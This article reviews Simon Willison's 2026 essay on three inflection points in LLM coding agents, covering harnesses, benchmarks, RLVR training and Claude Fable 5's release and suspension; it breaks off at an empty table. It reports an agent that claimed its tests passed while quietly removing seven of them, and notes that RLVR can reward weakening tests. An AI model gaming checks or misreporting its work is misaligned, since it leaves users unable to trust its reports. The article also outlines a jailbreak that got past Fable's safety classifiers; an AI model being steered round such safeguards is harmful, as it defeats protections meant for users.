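# Simon Willison's three LLM inflection points, November 2025 to November 2026

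## The essay, its author and what he means by an inflection point

*Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026) is an essay about large language models by Simon Willison, a British programmer, who published it on his blog on 24 November 2026. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions and use tools. Willison argues that three times within a year these models, and the coding agents that use them to work on software, passed a point where gradual improvement made something work that had not really worked before. He dates the changes to November 2025, to June and July 2026, and to September and October 2026. At the end he asks whether Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic had released weeks earlier, marks a fourth, but does not settle the question.

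Almost all the evidence in the essay is Willison's own experience. He cites no benchmark scores or surveys of other programmers, although he mentions game projects that people showed him at two conferences. His background, working habits and financial interests therefore matter more than they would for a paper that reported measurements.

### Willison's background and interests

Willison helped to create Django, a framework for building websites in Python, in 2003 and 2004. He later worked as a software architect at the *Guardian* and as an engineering director at Eventbrite, which had bought his start-up. He describes himself on his *About me* page as an independent open source developer. He created Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and LLM, a command-line program for working with language models. He coined the term "prompt injection" for an attack that hides instructions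 in material a model reads, so that the model acts for the attacker.

Willison has kept his blog since 2002, and his page of posts on coding agents has more than 250 entries. The November 2026 essay continues a series in which he takes stock of language models. He published long reviews of the field's developments in 2023 and 2024, and spoke at AI Engineer conferences in both years.

Willison earns part of his income from his blog. On 19 February 2026, he announced that after long resisting sponsorship he would sell weekly sponsorships, consisting of a text banner on the site and a message at the top of his newsletter. He said he would not write content in exchange. People who pay $10 a month get an additional monthly newsletter. Some sponsors sell to users of coding agents. The banner above the essay advertised a sign-up service for agents from WorkOS, and the one above his September talk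 advertised Greptile's AI code reviewers. He also works one day a week for Prime Radiant, an applied AI research lab, and does some consulting and training.

Willison has closer dealings with the companies that make the models than an ordinary customer does. He writes that the only payment he has accepted from them was from OpenAI, for his time at a preview of GPT-5 that the company filmed. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral often invite him to try products before release, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement and often with free credits for using the models. His access varies. In July 2026 he had a few days with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 before he wrote about it, but he first saw for himself what Anthropic's Claude Mythos could do when a restricted version went on general release. He does not say in the essay which of the models it discusses he had tried early.

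None of this gives much reason to doubt his reports of what happened on his own computer, and he readily criticises the vendors. Willison (2026), in his *Notes*, told Anthropic in July that it was losing users through uncertainty over access to Fable, and in September he wrote that coding agents make software engineering even harder. His enthusiasm is a more likely source of bias. He told an audience in May 2026 that he had a short bout of "LLM psychosis" over the previous winter holiday, when he started wildly ambitious projects with the new agents. He has since quietly retired quite a few of them. He is also an expert working largely on code he wrote himself, which puts him in about the best position to instruct an agent and notice when it has gone wrong.

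### Models, coding agents and harnesses

A language model on its own only produces text. To change a program, it needs other software to open files and run commands. Programmers call that software a harness. Anthropic's harness is Claude Code and OpenAI's is Codex. A coding agent is a model running inside a harness. Willison defines coding agents as systems in which an LLM writes code, and tools then compile, run or test it, in a loop.

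Suppose a programmer reports that a web page shows every date one day early and asks for a fix. The harness sends the model this request and a list of tools for searching, reading and editing files and running commands. The model replies with a request to search for the code that formats dates. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model's next output names a file to read, and the one after that contains an edit to a time-zone setting, which the harness saves. The model then requests a run of the test suite, the automatic checks that the programmer keeps with the code. One test fails because a second page relied on the old setting. The harness returns the error message, the model produces another edit, and this time the tests pass. The model then writes a short summary without requesting another tool, so the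 harness stops.

The model can recover from its mistakes because the loop returns the actual result of running the code. But mistakes can also compound. If the model misreads the failing test, its next edit makes things worse and every later step builds on that edit. A modest gain in the reliability of each step can therefore make a large difference to a job with dozens of steps.

A harness can be quite small. At the start of July 2026 Willison tried one he had built on his own LLM tool, with functions for searching, editing and writing files. He asked for a command-line program that would display the time in large characters made of text, and specified SwiftUI, Apple's toolkit for graphical interfaces. The reasoning from GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model he was using, included a note that SwiftUI does not suit a command-line program. The model then built one that printed the time as he had asked.

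The harness determines what a model can see and do, so any judgement about a coding agent is about both the model and the harness. When Willison writes that Opus 4.5 changed his working day, he means Opus 4.5 in the Claude Code harness.

### The keynote and the essay's claims

The essay grew out of a keynote at the AI Engineer Code Summit, a conference for people who build and use coding agents. The summit ran in San Francisco from 10 to 12 November 2026, with Google DeepMind as presenting sponsor. According to the organiser, AI Engineer (2026), Willison gave the talk, "2026 in LLMs", on the main stage on 11 November. The organiser's summary has the same three points as the essay: coding agents became everyday tools, models became capable of pursuing much larger goals, and generated games became enjoyable to Willison.

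Willison arrived at this scheme late in 2026. In May, he gave a talk at a Python conference, *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), in which he spoke of a single inflection point, November 2025. On 25 September he gave a longer survey in San Jose, *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), and reassured the audience that designing a game people enjoy was still work for humans. By 3 November he had changed his mind, and he sent his paying subscribers a newsletter with an item on "the October inflection point" for game development.

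The essay first discusses coding agents. In November 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and several variants. Willison had not been using Claude Code daily, because he had to correct it too often for it to save him time. He writes that with the new models, the agents got most of his everyday coding problems right.

For June and July 2026, he describes a new kind of model, which he calls "Fable class" after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He defines this as a model that can solve a problem by brute force if a person can define the goal and supply the necessary tools. He now expects this of any frontier model, meaning one of the most capable available at a given date.

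The change he dates to September and October 2026 was in 3D modelling and games. The leading LLMs could now produce credible 3D models of almost anything he asked for. One of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also turned a dull strategy game of his into one he found deeply entertaining. He calls Opus 5.5 the first model he had used that appeared to understand fun.

Willison is undecided about whether Fable 5.2 marks another inflection point or is one more incremental improvement. He reports getting an unusual amount done with it, including several releases of his own software within three weeks. If it is an inflection point, he suggests, its new ability is to build any software that a person can imagine and clearly describe.

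The products that figure in this account came out in the following order.

| Product | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 | OpenAI | 12 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | April 2026, to selected organisations only |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026; withdrawn after three days, restored 1 July |
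| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | by 16 September 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | by 10 November 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | November 2026, probably the 18th |

Several of these dates come from Willison's running notes and are less exact than the rest. On 13 November 2025 he wrote that GPT-5.1 had been announced the day before. He was using GPT-6 Astra to build a web page on 16 September 2026, and on 10 November he quoted Anthropic's guide to prompting Fable 5.2. On 18 November he updated his plug-in for Google's models for a Gemini 4 launch that day, most likely that of Neon. The keynote thus fell very close to the release of Fable 5.2, and when he published the essay he had used that model for a few weeks at most, whereas he had a year of hindsight on Opus 4.5.

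### "Inflection point" as a threshold

Willison explained the term most clearly in the September talk. He said that new models are usually incremental improvements, but now and then one "crosses an invisible line where something that didn't really work starts working". *November Inflection* (2026), a page on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, quotes his earlier remark about models that get incrementally better in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line".

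Willison uses "inflection point" to mean a threshold, which differs from its meaning in mathematics. There, it is a point where the curvature of a curve changes sign, so that a curve bending upwards starts to bend downwards or the reverse. The standard example is the S-shaped logistic curve, f(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Its second derivative, f(1 − f)(1 − 2f), is positive while f is below one half and negative once f is above it. The inflection point is therefore halfway up, where growth is fastest and starts to slow. An exponential curve gets steeper for ever and has no inflection point. Taken literally, Willison's term would mean that progress had just begun either to speed up or to slow down, and he claims neither.

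A little arithmetic shows how steady improvement can produce such a threshold. Let a job take a programmer t minutes by hand. With an agent it takes r minutes to give the instructions and check the result, and a further c minutes to put things right when the result is wrong. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time with the agent is r + (1 − p)c, and the agent saves time only when

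p > 1 − (t − r)/c.

A programmer might need 30 minutes to do a job alone. Giving it to an agent takes 10 minutes of instructing and checking, plus an hour of untangling if the result is bad. The agent then saves time on average only if it succeeds more than two thirds of the time. With the agent, the job takes an average of 34 minutes at a 60% success rate and 28 minutes at 70%, so a modest improvement in the model is enough to make handing the job over the sensible habit. This is close to Willison's description of Claude Code before and after Opus 4.5.

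The threshold also depends on the person. Someone who checks results quickly has a small r, and someone working on unfamiliar code has a large c, so the same model can pass the threshold for Willison in November and for a colleague in March, or never. In that sense his claims are about use, and other users' reports bear on them as directly as test scores do. Whether the models' underlying abilities also jumped is a separate question.

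Willison said in May that the importance of November had taken a little while to become clear, and in the description of his blog tag for the subject he wrote that the month "felt like" an inflection point. In an earlier social media post, which Lenny's Newsletter lists among the references for an interview with him, he credited the change to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In the essay he names GPT-5.1 as the OpenAI model, and he doesn't include GPT-5.2 in his list of OpenAI's November releases. The slip is small and doesn't affect his account of Opus 4.5, but it suggests that he noticed the change in his work first and matched it to particular models afterwards.

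Two days after the essay appeared, the engineer Andrew O'Shei (2026) replied with a stricter test in *Real AI inflection points alter system architecture*. He argued that a genuine inflection point changes how engineers design systems or what those systems cost to run. For instance, a capability might become dependable enough that a team can remove the defensive code it had built around the model. O'Shei would rather count the failures that have stopped happening than the demonstrations that have improved. He does not apply this test to Willison's three cases individually. The coding agents of November 2025 would probably pass it, since Willison mostly reports no longer seeing errors he used to have to correct. The enjoyable games would be less likely to pass, because a game that one programmer likes playing need not change how anyone designs or pays for software.

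## November 2025: coding agents become reliable enough for daily work

Claude Code was nine months old in November 2025, and Willison still had to correct it too often to rely on it every day. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Willison (2026) recalls that the agents' code mostly worked in that period, but only if the user paid very close attention to it. Anyone who asked for a complete Mac application might well get "a buggy pile of rubbish".

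Max Woolf, a data scientist in San Francisco, had a similar experience. On the *Codex* page of his blog, Woolf (2026) describes asking GitHub's Copilot agent in November for a small piece of Python to cut a grid of generated pictures into separate files. The code had mistakes in places his instructions had not covered, such as mixing up rows and columns. He fixed them with a few more prompts and thought he had still saved time. In his day job, though, he found the same agent running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 no help, and it tended to produce overlong notebooks.

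Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on AI at OpenAI and Tesla, was harsher. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in October 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that agents "just don't work". He said they had no functioning memory and could not reliably handle complex tasks on a computer, and he expected fixing these problems to take a decade.

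### The November releases

OpenAI announced GPT-5.1 on 12 November and opened it to developers the next day. The model spends fewer tokens on easy requests and more on hard ones. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a version only for coding agents. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes how the company trained it on ordinary software work, such as reviewing code and preparing pull requests (proposed changes to a project), and on tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in the Codex harness.

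OpenAI also trained this model in "compaction". A model's context window limits how much text it can take in at once, and a long coding job fills it with old commands and error messages. With compaction, the agent prunes that history when the window is nearly full, keeps what matters most and continues in a fresh window. OpenAI reported internal runs of more than 24 hours. Claude Code already summarised its history in a similar way, but OpenAI had now trained a model to work across compactions.

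Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Opus models are larger and more expensive than Sonnet models, and their price had kept many people from using them for everyday work. Anthropic cut the price from $15 to $5 per million input tokens and from $75 to $25 per million output tokens. Willison (2025) called the new price a big relief in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*.

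| Model | Release | Price per million tokens (input / output) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | $3 / $15 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | $2 / $12 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | $1.25 / $10 (GPT-5.1 family) | 77.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | $5 / $25 | 80.9% |

The last column gives results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the code makes the project's tests pass. The Claude and Codex-Max scores come from *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025), which took them from Anthropic. Opus 4.5 led Sonnet 4.5 by 3.7 percentage points, or about 18 problems in 500. Its failure rate was 19.1%, about a sixth lower than Sonnet 4.5's 22.8%. OpenAI's 77.9% for Codex-Max came partly from a new setting that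 lets the model think for longer. Codex-Max scored 76.5% at the setting OpenAI had used for GPT-5.1-Codex, which scored 73.7%.

Results on other tests were mixed. Codex-Max improved much more on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built from paid freelance jobs, rising from 66.3% to 79.9%. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.5 level with GPT-5.1 and behind Gemini 3 Pro on its general index, but first on a hard set of command-line tasks, with 44%. Kanchwala reports that Opus 4.5 succeeded at only half of the few jobs the technology site ZDNet gave it. It failed to build a working WordPress plug-in and badly rewrote a function that handled currency.

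A customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in tool calls and in building the code. Anthropic chose which customers to quote, so the figure is probably flattering. But for someone running an agent, a reduction that large may matter more than the headline score, because it would make a long session noticeably smoother even if the final success rate moved only a little.

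### Willison's first test of Opus 4.5

Willison had a preview of Opus 4.5 for the weekend before its release. He used it in Claude Code to prepare a new version of sqlite-utils, his tool for working with databases. In two days the model did most of the work on 20 commits (saved sets of changes), which added 2,022 lines and deleted 1,173 across 39 files.

The preview expired at eight on Sunday evening, with a few issues still open. Willison switched back to Sonnet 4.5 and "kept on working at the same pace". In a post the next day he called Opus 4.5 an excellent model, but wrote that he was not confident his work had shown any meaningful difference between the two. He blamed himself for running out of tasks that were slightly too hard for the best models. He also wished that AI companies would publish prompts that failed on the old model and succeeded on the new one, such as a prompt that failed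 on Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded on Opus 4.5.

In an essay a year later, Willison described the same model as the first he had used in Claude Code that generally produced the right result by default. He quoted Anthropic's statement that tasks nearly impossible for Sonnet 4.5 were now within reach, and added, "This held up." The essay does not mention the Sunday evening when he couldn't tell the two models apart.

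The weekend was a weak test, as he said at the time. By Sunday evening he had presumably settled most of the design, and Sonnet 4.5 was finishing code that already had a clear pattern to follow. He was also reading and directing the work, so his own speed probably limited the pace as much as the model's did. Only a few issues were left, and an agent that succeeds four times in five will get five small jobs in a row right about a third of the time. Sonnet 4.5 could therefore have had one good evening and still be the less reliable model.

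Still, the 2025 post is the only side-by-side comparison Willison recorded at the time, and it doesn't fit his later account well. If he could keep up the same pace with Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code was already speeding up that kind of work before Opus 4.5 came out. He may have thought poorly of the older model because of other tasks, or because he hadn't used it much. Either way, the change was less abrupt than his essay suggests.

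### How his verdict changed

Willison changed his mind in December. His blog's collection *15 posts tagged "november-2025-inflection"* (2026) includes a mid-December post about JustHTML, a program by Emil Stenström that reads web pages according to the official standard. Stenström had built it in Python with coding agents, checking it against a large public collection of tests. Willison asked Codex, running OpenAI's new GPT-5.2, to translate it into JavaScript with as little effort of his own as possible. The job took four and a half hours, during which he decorated a Christmas tree and watched a film, and it worked better than he had expected.

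He then had Claude Code write a JavaScript interpreter in Python, again with an existing set of tests as the target. He sent 37 prompts over a couple of days, mostly from his phone, and the agent made more than 2,400 tool calls. In his May talk, Willison made fun of the result as a slow, buggy and insecure program that nobody needed. But he had seen an agent work for hours with very little instruction, which he could not have seen during the sqlite-utils weekend because he had been there the whole time.

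On 4 January 2026 Willison (2026) first called the change an inflection point, and credited it to "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November". The date is wrong for GPT-5.2. Willison (2025) had himself reported that model's announcement on 11 December, in *GPT-5.2*. Martin Fowler's *November Inflection* also lists GPT-5.2 among the November releases. Fowler quotes Willison's January post, so he may well have picked up the error there.

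From April onwards Willison named GPT-5.1 instead. It was released in November, but the model that had impressed him in December was GPT-5.2. His posts at the time of the GPT-5.1 releases cover prices, benchmark scores, technical features and his usual test of drawing a pelican on a bicycle, where he thought GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5. He recorded no change in how he worked. The case for a sudden improvement in OpenAI's models during November therefore rests mostly on what he said months later. Even for December, the review *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* judged GPT-5.2 good but short of the step change its benchmark scores implied.

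His descriptions of the threshold have also shifted. In April he said that agents' code used to "mostly work" and now did what he asked almost all of the time. In May he said that agents had gone "from often-work to mostly-work", so the phrase that described agents before the change in April described them after it in May. He was describing his growing trust in the agents, and he never counted successes and failures. He also said in May that the importance of November only became clear after a while, which fits the record better than the essay does.

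### How verifiable rewards train a model to code

In May, Willison also explained the improvement, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of 2025 on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) and that the results became apparent in November. In RLVR, a model attempts a task, a program checks the answer, and the model earns a reward if the answer passes. Code suits this method because, as he put it on the podcast, it either works or it doesn't. Nobody can write a comparable program to check whether an essay is good or a lawsuit is sound.

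Neither company publishes its exact method, but published versions work roughly as follows. The developer collects many tasks that a computer can mark. One might be a copy of a real project with a known bug, and tests that fail now and should pass once the bug is fixed. The model then tries the task several times, each time in a separate sandbox where it can read and edit files and run commands. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. It might start with the wrong file in one attempt and start by reproducing the bug in another.

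When an attempt ends, the training software runs the tests and gives a reward r of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. It then compares each attempt with the average of the group:

A = r − (average r of the group)

If the model makes eight attempts and two pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each success gets A = +0.75 and each failure gets A = −0.25.

The software then uses these numbers to change the model. Each attempt is a long chain of tokens, and the model's weights, the many billions of numbers inside it, determine how probable each token was at its place in the chain. The software works out how a small change in the weights would make each attempt more or less probable, multiplies that change by the attempt's value of A, and adds the results together. Everything the model wrote in the two successful attempts becomes a little more likely in similar situations, and everything it wrote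 in the six failures becomes a little less likely. The software leaves out the text that came back from the tools, since the model did not write it. It usually also limits how far the weights can move in one round, so that a lucky success doesn't distort the model. Then it goes on to the next task.

Nobody tells the model which steps were good. If successful attempts usually included running the tests before finishing, the model becomes more likely to run them. Useless steps in a successful attempt get the same credit, but they appear just as often in failures, so the effect mostly cancels out over many tasks. A model can learn useful habits for an agent this way, such as rereading an error message or abandoning a fix that isn't working.

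If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, A is zero for each attempt and the model learns nothing from the task. The developer therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time, and has to find harder ones as the model improves.

The model also learns only what the check measures. Tests show whether a program gives the right output, but they show little about whether the code is short or easy to maintain. This fits Karpathy's complaints in January 2026 that the new agents left dead code behind and would write 1,000 lines for something they could cut to 100 as soon as he asked. A model can also earn the reward by weakening the tests. In *45 Thoughts About Agents*, Steve Newman, who writes the newsletter Second Thoughts, describes a similar case from ordinary use. He told an agent to change some code and make sure that all the tests passed. It reported success, but he found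 a passing remark in its output that seven tests would not fit the new code, so it would remove them.

RLVR explains well why agents improved during 2025, and why they improved more at coding than at work that is harder to grade. It explains less well why the change came in November, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both been training models this way for months. Willison was also inferring the cause from outside the companies. OpenAI confirmed in its announcement that it trained Codex-Max on realistic software tasks, but Anthropic's announcement contains nothing about how it trained Opus 4.5 to code. If the training produced steady gains, the change must have been sudden because more and more users found that handing a job over had begun to save time.

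### Other programmers who noticed a change

Karpathy's reversal is the best known. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and in December the proportions were reversed. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about twenty years of programming. By late February he was saying, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". As an example he described an agent that took 30 minutes to build a dashboard for analysing video, solving problems on its own. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he thought the same job would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

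His February remark that earlier agents did not work is an exaggeration, since he had been leaving a fifth of his coding to them. He did say that the remark came with asterisks. In January he had also warned that anyone with code that matters should watch the agents "like a hawk", because they now made subtle errors of understanding rather than syntax errors. But he changed his mind about agents within about three months, even though publicly dismissing them in October had given him some reason not to.

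Woolf gives the most detail. He had explained in May 2025 why he rarely used language models, and he suspected Anthropic of releasing Opus 4.5 just before Thanksgiving to bury a disappointing product. He asked it for a program to collect data about the videos on a YouTube channel. The program worked the first time, on up to 20,000 videos, and he thought it more robust than his own 2021 version, although it printed his secret access key on the screen. For years he had also tested new models by asking for a simple word-cloud program in the programming language Rust, and had only ever got half-finished code. The Rust projects he tried with Opus 4.5 went far better than he expected, and by February he was calling it and its successors "an order of magnitude better" than models released only months before.

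However, Woolf changed his own methods at the same time. Before the first test, he had Opus 4.5 draft a long file of rules for the agent and added his own preferences, such as which software libraries to use. He also began to write his requests as detailed documents, and soon moved from Copilot to Claude Code. He says the rules file might be the main difference between people who get good results and people who get bad ones. To find out how much of the improvement came from Opus 4.5, he would have had to give Sonnet 4.5 the same rules and requests.

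Newman, who was also struck by the new agents, had programmed for decades before stopping in early 2023. When he came back, he connected a set of personal tools to Gmail, Slack, WhatsApp and about a dozen other services, and did most of that work in a weekend. He found that he could be productive without looking at the code at all, which he believed had not been possible before Opus 4.5. He offers that only as an impression, and he was not in a strong position to compare because he had been away from programming for most of the period before that model's release.

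Fowler's short page is weaker evidence than his reputation suggests, because it relies largely on other people's accounts. Besides Willison, he quotes the programmer Adam Tornhill, who realised afterwards that he had written his last line of code by hand some time in late 2025. Fowler himself credits the combination of Opus 4.5 and the Claude Code harness.

Several others gave a similar date. The writer and former software executive Paul Ford wrote in the *New York Times* in February that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. LeadDev quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes the *Pragmatic Engineer* newsletter, calling the November and December releases "the tipping point". Chris Ashworth, whose company makes software for theatre lighting and sound, distrusts the whole technology and had nothing to gain by praising it. He had tried AI tools repeatedly over two years and thought them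 garbage. He tried again in January and was astonished to build, within a few days, a lighting program for an audience of three people.

Most of these accounts come from 2026, when the idea of a November turning point was already circulating. But one enthusiast, McKay Wrigley, wrote *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5* in early December, after about two weeks with the model and before Willison gave the moment a name. Wrigley considered it the best model available for code and for agents, and was surprised that so few people were treating it as a major event.

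The agreement is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because Willison collected many of these accounts himself under a tag for posts about the November change. People who noticed nothing had less reason to write, though some did. In January the programmer terabytest asked on the forum Hacker News, in *Ask HN*, whether anyone had evidence that agents produced code an architect would sign off on, because the results reported online were so unlike terabytest's own. The post drew 454 votes. Dan Luu, who has used AI heavily since that November, writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that agents still do things for which you would immediately fire a human.

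### Other explanations for the change

A better harness could make an old model look like a new one. *Claude Code Hits Different*, published in the newsletter Interconnects early in 2026, raises this possibility. Its author had used coding agents heavily for months and agreed that there had been a real jump, but noticed it only weeks after Opus 4.5 was added to Claude Code, and suspected a small change to the product. Newman points out that the harness changes faster than the models, since models arrive months apart and Claude Code sometimes has several releases in a day. On the day it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic also changed Claude Code's planning mode so that the agent asks questions first and then writes a plan the user can edit.

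Willison's weekend test gives this explanation some support. He kept the same harness, changed only the model, and saw no difference. But Interconnects does not identify the change that might have caused the jump. A change to Claude Code also would not explain why Codex impressed Willison in the same few weeks, unless OpenAI improved its own harness by a similar amount. The two causes are also hard to separate because the companies train their models to work in these harnesses.

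The lower price probably mattered more than people usually acknowledge. At the old price of $15 and $75 per million tokens, few people would have left an Opus model running all day. With the release, Anthropic also removed the Opus-specific limits for subscribers and raised the overall limits on its Max and Team Premium plans, giving subscribers on those plans about as much Opus as they had previously had of Sonnet. In November, many people therefore got a better model than the one they were used to and could use Anthropic's top model every day for the first time.

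Opus 4.5 could even be cheaper to use than Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic says that at medium effort it matched Sonnet 4.5's best SWE-bench Verified score with 76% fewer output tokens. At that rate, a job that took Sonnet 4.5 a million output tokens, costing $15, would take Opus 4.5 240,000, costing $6. The saving on the whole job would be smaller, because an agent resends the conversation to the model at every step and Opus 4.5's input tokens cost more. A lower price can explain why more people used Opus 4.5, but not why they had to correct it less.

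Both companies loosened their limits further around Christmas. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) doubled individual subscribers' usage limits from 25 to 31 December, and OpenAI doubled Codex limits until 1 January, according to Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday*. Earlier, in November, Anthropic (2025) had given subscribers $250 or $1,000 of credit for using Claude Code on the web and on phones. Those credits expired on 22 November, two days before Opus 4.5 appeared. They may have introduced people to Claude Code, but they can't have made the new model seem better than it was. People also went on praising the agents long after the Christmas offers ended.

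Willison and Fowler offer free time as the explanation. In Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union* (2026), Willison describes engineers who took time off over the holidays, started tinkering and realised that the agents now worked. It was also the first Christmas since Claude Code's release, so some of them were probably discovering what agents had been able to do since September. That would help explain why Karpathy says December when the models came out in November. The public code contributions of Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, show the same delay, with few until November and a sharp increase in December, January and February.

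Over the holidays, people also began using the agents for new projects, often for fun. Interconnects notes that the models were much easier to use when building from scratch than when working in a company's existing code. Willison's two big December projects also came with ready-made tests, so the agent could check whether it had succeeded. Someone who maintained an old program in November and wrote new ones in December would have seen a large improvement even with the same model.

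Enthusiasm also spread from one programmer to another. Woolf read excited posts about Opus 4.5 while he was testing it, Fowler quoted Willison, and Willison quoted Karpathy, who predicted a lot of "AI hype productivity theater" for 2026. Excitement can make people forgive mistakes and remember successes, and Willison's abandoned holiday projects suggest that it affected him too. It is less likely to explain Ashworth's findings, which he disliked, or Karpathy's decision to hand over most of his coding after years of doing it himself.

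## June and July 2026: models that pursue a goal with whatever tools they have

Willison could describe an everyday coding job to the agents of November 2025 and usually get the right result. He dates the change to June and July 2026, when models could also handle problems where he knew what he wanted but not how to get there. He first saw this in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic's customers could use for three days in June before the US government intervened.

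### The release, suspension and return of Fable 5

Fable 5 grew out of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find security flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for it. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June, describing it as a "Mythos-class" model made safe for general use.

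The safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that look for requests about hacking and other dangerous subjects. When a classifier flags a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 can answer it instead. Users then see a message about the switch, according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the classifiers would block some harmless requests at first. It released Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities without those classifiers, to a limited group on the same day as Fable 5.

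Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use it at no extra charge until 22 June.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. As far as the company could tell, the method was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic said the demonstration it had seen turned up only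 a few minor vulnerabilities, which were already known and which other public models could also find. This is only Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in defending its product. Willison (2026) linked to the statement the next day and called the affair "nuts".

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, nineteen days after withdrawing it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce between the company and the Trump administration. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

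Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* traces the bypass to a report from Amazon. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also made the product more cautious. The risk analysis company RANE (2026) noted that some routine coding and debugging would now fall back to Opus 4.8, and debugging was the kind of work that had impressed Willison most.

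### What "Fable class" means

Anthropic uses "Mythos-class" for a level of ability, while Willison defines "Fable class" by how a model works. Given a goal and the necessary tools, a model in this class solves the problem "with brute force".

In Willison's examples, brute force seems to mean that the model makes many attempts, writes whatever tools it lacks, and checks each result before going on. This is looser than the usual meaning in computing, which is trying every possibility. No agent can do that with a bug, because nobody has a list of all the possible causes.

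Persistence of this kind can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds one time in five would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Real attempts are less independent, since a model that has misunderstood a problem can fail ten times for the same reason.

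The model also has to recognise a success when it gets one. Suppose its check always accepts a correct result but wrongly accepts a bad one with probability f. If the model stops at the first result that the check accepts, the chance that this result is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

If p is still one in five and the check accepts one in ten bad results, the final answer is right only 71% of the time. If the check accepts one in a hundred, the final answer is right 96% of the time. Extra attempts don't raise these percentages, because the agent stops as soon as the check accepts a result.

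Before Fable, coding agents could already keep trying for hours, but the two long jobs Willison gave them in December 2025 came with ready-made tests. Fable could also devise its own way of checking its work. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, said Fable was the first model he had used that debugged so methodically. It took measurements, added logs and confirmed that the fix worked before reporting success, although nothing in Claude Code's instructions told it to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this remark in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, along with Anthropic's advice to give Fable criteria for checking its own results. Cherny was praising his employer's product, but his description fits what Willison saw on his own computer.

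The largest example of brute force from these months did have a ready-made check. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Jarred Sumner, who leads it and works at Anthropic, used an early version of the Mythos and Fable model to rewrite it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had plagued Bun. Willison (2026) discussed the project on 8 July. Agents working in parallel wrote more than a million lines of code in about 11 days and tested them against a suite of a million checks. Sumner read the agents' output for problems. When he found one, he changed the process generating the code rather than the code itself. Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed.

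Sumner put the cost at about $165,000 at public prices. Readers can reconstruct the bill from Fable 5's rates, including the $1 per million tokens that The Decoder lists for cached input (text the model has recently processed).

| Tokens used for the Bun rewrite | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|
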